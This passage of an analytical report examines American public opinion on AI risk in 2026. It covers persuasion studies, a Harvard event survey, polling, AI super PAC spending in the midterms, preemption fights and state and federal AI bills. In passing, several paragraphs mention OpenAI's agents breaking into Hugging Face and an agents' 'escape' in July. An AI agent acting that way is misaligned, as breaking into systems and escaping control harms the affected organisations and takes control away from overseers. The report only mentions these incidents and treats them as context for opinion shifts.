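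Personal stories made both risks feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. An effect of that size would place a typical participant above about 64 percent of the comparison group. The personal stories' effect on policy views was much less consistent. Compared with the expert's story, they raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but for science funding by only 0.16. Policy views hardly changed among people who already knew something about science funding.

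AI policy partly resembles both subjects. The parties differ less over it than over most issues, which should make opinions easier to change, but most people have already heard a good deal about AI. Support for some policies is also so high that a message could hardly raise it. When 86 percent already favour independent safety standards, a campaign would gain more by making supporters care about the issue than by finding new ones.

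### A book event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

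Of about 180 people present, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, although 61 percent of people chose the same range both times. Twenty-nine people moved up and six moved down. The shift depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

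| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The familiarity groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to move does not explain why newcomers shifted more. The downward shift among experts comes from only two people. Respondents reported their earlier familiarity after the event, which may exaggerate the pattern, because people who have just heard an hour of unfamiliar arguments may decide they had known very little.

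Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. Agreement was unusually high even before the talk. When YouGov put the same sentence to American voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 70 percent agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent did. The typical audience member already believed that AI had about an even chance of destroying or disempowering humanity. An evening talk with that title attracts people who find the idea plausible, and they may be easier to persuade than people who didn't attend.

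The study had no control group. Over several months, many other things could have changed the audience's minds, but little besides the talk can have done so in an hour. A more serious problem is that people knew the speaker's views when they answered the same questions again, so some may have given the answers they thought he wanted. The speaker and the moderator were also the researchers, and the speaker had co-written the book under discussion. A better design would offer seats by lottery and send both surveys to winners and losers. This would separate the effect of the talk from differences between people who apply and people who don't, though it would still provide little evidence about people who would never apply.

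Kestin and Soares also found that confidence rose, most among newcomers. They suggest that the audience had gained clarity, which is possible, but one persuasive hour can also make people more confident than they should be.

### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

Two Quinnipiac University polls offer a rough test, outside the laboratory, of whether the events of 2026 changed minds. In March, 55 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By the time Quinnipiac published its next result, on 30 September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, AI workers had asked for a way to slow down and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. In that second poll, 53 percent expected more harm than good, and the share expecting more good was 34 percent both times.

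Sampling error limits what this comparison can show. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a Turkish news agency's report, gives 1,202 respondents for September. If weighting reduced the precision of both polls equally, the September margin was about 3.6 points. The margin for the change between them is then

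√(3.3² + 3.6²) ≈ 4.9 points

The true change was therefore probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. That rules out another rise like the previous year's 11 points, at least on this question and by the end of September. There could still have been a small rise, or a larger one that had already faded.

A fall in the spring could also have hidden a rise after July. Data from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel make this less likely. Its members' expectations of harm to the country hardly changed between the spring and the second round of interviews, which ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

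More people may also have come to fear extinction without expecting AI to make their own daily lives worse. YouGov described concern about AI as rising quickly in its 18–21 September poll, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings. The timing is consistent with the news having raised concern, but neither poll can separate the effect of the news from other causes.

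National averages can also hide different trends among groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If alarming coverage were the main cause, conservatives should have become more worried too, especially since right-leaning outlets wrote more about annihilation than left-leaning ones, at least until 2024. Liberals' distrust of an administration that promotes AI more likely explains the gap.

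### How large the effects are and how long they last

On this evidence, a few headlines change answers by a fraction of a step, and an hour of argument can shift an interested newcomer's view by around 12 percentage points. People who knew the subject well changed their views least at Harvard and in the science funding experiment. If the same is true of the general public and AI risk, the 2024 headlines would probably have less effect today, because many more people have heard the argument. New evidence, such as a real break-in by AI agents, might still persuade people who have stopped responding to predictions.

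Little is known about how long these changes in opinion last. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same survey that showed the headlines, and the Harvard audience answered on the same evening. Repeated polls provide only limited evidence. In 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. By March 2025 the figure was 37 percent, which suggests that the alarm of 2023 had partly worn off. Three months later it was back up to 43 percent, more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. Concern about extinction can therefore rise six points in one spring without an event on that scale, so a similar rise after the summer of 2026 would be weak evidence that the warnings had caused it.

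## What elections, companies and lawmakers did with public concern

Politicians have most reason to act on public concern about AI when people would change their vote over it, when the parties differ enough for a vote to express it, and when a legislator is willing to write a bill and find support for it. Few Americans choose candidates because of AI, and the public sees little difference between the parties on it. Legislators willing to sponsor bills have been easier to find, especially in the states. Towns that held votes on data centres did not depend on these conditions, because residents decided the question themselves.

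### How much AI matters to voters

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In July 2026, less than 0.5 percent named the advance of computers and technology (Gallup, 2026). In another Gallup series, the share was 1 percent or less in each of seven surveys. The July interviews ended two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The category also leaves out people who fear losing their job to AI but answer "jobs" or "the economy".

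People rarely choose AI from a list either. The polls in the table come from both political sides. Echelon Insights (2026) is a Republican firm, while *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (Navigator Research, 2026) and *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) report surveys by a progressive polling project.

| Poll | Respondents | What they could choose | Share choosing AI |
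|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May 2026 | Likely voters in contested congressional districts | One top priority for Congress | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Voters | The biggest issue facing the country | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Voters | The biggest and second biggest issues | 4% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | Registered voters | Their two most important issues | 6% |
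| Navigator Research, September 2026, in Boudreau | Americans | Several priorities for the president and Congress | 16% |

More people choose AI when they can pick more issues, so they seem to add it after the cost of living, which 60 percent chose in the September survey. Still, 16 percent chose AI, more than double the 7 percent who had named it in December. Boudreau published the result nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so part of the rise may have been temporary.

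Candidates had little reason to think that voters wanted to hear about AI. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters which issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to talk about. Twenty-nine percent named an economic issue, and AI was not among the issues that at least 4 percent named. In Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 percent expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

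The summer's incidents did not change the order of voters' priorities. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported in October that the economy came first, and that clear majorities in both parties also called the future of democracy very important to their vote. The economy, health care and the war with Iran topped Gallup's list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reported that half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" and half said the same of health care.

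The exit polls seem to contradict this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. But a voter can call any number of issues a major factor, and in the TrueDot survey a few days earlier, far fewer said that data centres had affected their vote. Opponents of data centres mostly worry about electricity bills, so the issue is also a poor measure of concern about superintelligence.

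### Which party voters trust

Neither party has an advantage on AI. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 20 percent of voters thought the Republicans were better on it and 19 percent the Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2026). Another 33 percent thought neither was good, and 24 percent saw little difference. In the July survey by Daniller and colleagues, 23 percent agreed with the Republicans on AI policy, 22 percent with the Democrats and 51 percent with neither. The share choosing neither was the highest of 12 policy areas, followed by the budget deficit at 33 percent. Neither party had a clear lead in AP-NORC's September poll either.

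Someone who wants AI slowed down has no obvious party to vote for. Either party could try to win these people over, but most voters in both parties want the public protected from AI, so a candidate who promises this gains little unless an opponent refuses to do the same. In May, Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, found that 80 percent of registered voters, including 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans, would put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation when regulating AI.

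In the same poll, 77 percent considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. This is consistent with the low rankings, because people can find many things urgent and still vote on the price of food. Among voters under 30, 69 percent called it urgent, compared with 84 percent of those aged 65 and over, although young adults' concern about AI has grown the most.

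Labow reports that 31 percent of adults approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and Fortune reports that 67 percent disapproved. Few of those who disapproved can have wanted him to go faster, since hardly anyone in the same sample thought AI was developing too slowly. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want".

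The 67 percent is nevertheless weak evidence of anger about AI specifically. In July, 34 percent of adults approved of Trump's performance as president and 64 percent disapproved, according to Daniller and colleagues. His rating on AI is almost identical, so many respondents probably gave their opinion of Trump rather than of his AI policy.

### Political spending in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs tried to make AI matter more in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign if it does not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

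Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

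Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 model of building a large fund, spending it against candidates who favour strict rules and helping friendly ones in both parties. In July, Stan (2026) described the aim in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Such a campaign can work even if voters don't care about AI, because legislators will know why the advertisements are running even when they are about something else.

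Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, was the obvious target for Leading the Future when he ran for Congress in the June Democratic primary for Manhattan's 12th District. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is still 42 percent of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

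Bores's defeat suited neither side well. He was Public First's candidate and lost despite nearly twice as much outside spending in his favour. Leading the Future removed the legislator it most wanted to punish, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports.

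The networks were much more cautious in the autumn. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The final share was probably a little higher, because one Senate race in South Carolina took about 6 percent of the $79 million. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That is a plausible explanation, but money in safe seats also buys goodwill from people who are almost certain to be in Congress.

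Some of the money was hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the same analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to a request for comment.

### What the results owe to AI

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham's Senate campaign. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

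The defeats were a poor return on the industry's money, but AI probably had little to do with most of them. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had been punishing opponents of AI regulation, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better than the others. The simpler explanation is that Republicans did badly overall. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reports that voters cared most about the economy and preferred the Democrats on it, as they did on nearly everything except immigration.

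Ohio is the best case for concern about data centres having affected an election. They were an issue in the Senate campaign, in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted. CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown. But big majorities opposed one in every contested Senate state, and a winning candidate nearly always carries a group that includes most of the electorate. Brown also led heavily among independents, younger voters and people who thought the economy was doing badly.

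In a national exit poll, most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that this opposition "benefited Democratic candidates". That is doubtful, because most Republican voters in the poll also opposed a local data centre and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Democrats were also more hostile to data centres before the campaign began, so opponents would be more likely to vote for Democrats even if the issue had changed no one's vote. A better test would compare how far Democrats outperformed their party's usual result in places with and without a data centre dispute.

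In October, before the votes were counted, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million to spend on the next Congress.

### Preemption

The networks disagree mainly about preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making their own AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

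Most voters had probably never heard of the provision, so public opinion is unlikely to explain that margin. Opponents of the industry won because well-placed people had their own reasons to resist. The most visible pressure came from other politicians. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their powers, and senators worried about the provision's effect on state laws that protect children and musicians.

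Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose laws the administration considered too burdensome also risked losing some federal broadband money. The order could discourage states from legislating, but only Congress or the courts can override a state law. That is why Leading the Future was still campaigning for national rules in November 2026.

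Polls show little support for simply blocking state AI laws. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, the most popular choice was to let states regulate AI until Congress acts. But voters don't strongly prefer state regulation. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, Balara found them split over who should oversee AI: 28 percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Five months later, when voters could assign "a great deal" of responsibility to several bodies, 54 percent assigned it to the industry, 51 percent to the federal government and 39 percent to the states.

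The industry came first in both polls, which is surprising given how few people trust its leaders. Some respondents may have meant that companies should be accountable for their products, not that they should write their own rules. Either way, voters reject preemption that leaves nothing in place of state laws, but a strict federal law that replaced them might be quite popular.

### State laws on frontier AI

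California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers whose failures led to catastrophic harm.

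SB 53 probably passed when the other bill failed because SB 53 required less of companies, which weakened the opposition to it. A change in public opinion is a less likely explanation, because concern in Pew's surveys barely changed between 2024 and 2025.

In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Illinois followed in July 2026, the month after Bores lost his primary, even though Leading the Future may have meant that race as a warning to other states. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

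A few legislators in each state did most of the work, and public opinion seems to have allowed them to act more than it pushed them to. A politician who votes for safety rules that large majorities favour runs little risk with voters but does risk opposition from donors, and the attack on Bores increased that risk. AI's low priority among voters helps the industry, since a governor who weakens a bill in private negotiations is unlikely to lose many votes over it.

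### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress are willing to sponsor much stronger measures. The strictest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Most Republican voters supported it in the Data for Progress poll, but both lawmakers who announced it are on the left. Republican legislators risk little by ignoring these voters as long as so few of them base their vote on AI, and they would have to oppose their own president to support the bill.

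The AI Kill Switch Act has an advantage over Sanders's bill because it has sponsors from both parties. Its title also matches the most popular idea in the AI Policy Institute's poll, a guaranteed "off switch", though support would probably fall once opponents described the costs. Supporters can argue for such a bill more easily from the agents' escape in July than from any poll, because the escape was a concrete event.

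### Company leaders and the White House

The heads of three leading AI companies asked for regulation in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares proposals that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published within five weeks of one another. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and none wanted a broad crackdown on AI.

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the start to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a body like FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund and the government oversees. The new body's reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman proposed an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that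 would certify countries and companies and deny frontier models to those that failed to comply.

All three also preferred national rules to differing state laws, as does Leading the Future, though the agency Amodei proposes would be far stricter than the light regulation that network wants. Within OpenAI, Altman calls for certification while Brockman finances a campaign for light rules. Brockman is spending his own money, but legislators will probably still consider where he works.

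The charge that regulation protects established companies also applies to these plans, because start-ups and developers of open models would find a complicated certification process much harder to complete. Limiting the law to the few most powerful models would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a successful start-up would eventually reach the threshold.

Later in the year some company leaders went beyond rules for testing and accepted that the speed of development was itself a problem. Altman and Amodei supported "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic delayed a training run. Mark Zuckerberg wanted each company to set its own pace, and Jensen Huang dismissed the darkest predictions. Public concern probably explains little of the shift. The companies cited automated research, misbehaving agents and unfinished safety work, although a company preparing to sell shares also has reason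 to care about its reputation.

The White House has publicly championed deregulation and resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. But it intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios reports that officials privately admit they can't keep a completely hands-off approach. They had acted because they feared cyberattacks, not because of polls. The administration evidently accepts that the government may sometimes hold back a model, but it still rejects the general slowdown that most Americans say they want.

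### The argument from China

The main reason the administration gives is that China would take the lead. The strongest version of this argument is that a slowdown in the United States alone would not make the world safer, because the most capable systems, which can be used in cyberattacks and war, would belong to a government that is not accountable to voters, and the United States would lose the influence it needs to set international rules. The argument depends largely on how close China is to the United States in AI and whether it would agree to slow down too.

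Campaigners reply that Americans have heard this argument and would still accept slower progress, and there is good evidence for that. Large majorities supported safety standards in Quinnipiac's September poll, even if development slowed as a result, and chose caution in the Fox News poll that mentioned China. Pew Research Center reported in July that about four in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 percent thought it not too or not at all important.

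The public favours this caution even though few people think the United States is ahead. In the same survey, 36 percent thought China was already more advanced, while only 16 percent of people who use chatbots and 9 percent of those who don't thought the United States was. Stewart, the teacher in Utah, rejected the reasoning behind the race, that "they're doing it, so we have to do it."

These polls measure what people would accept, but voters who are willing to let China catch up may be wrong about how much harm that would do. None of the polls described what a Chinese lead might mean in practice. If one did, support for slowing down would probably fall somewhat, as support for other AI policies does when a question includes the case against them.

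Voters are also less united on whether the United States and China should slow down together. In May, Balara found that 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. A Republican president who refuses to negotiate a joint slowdown with China is therefore closer to his own voters on that question than on the speed of AI.
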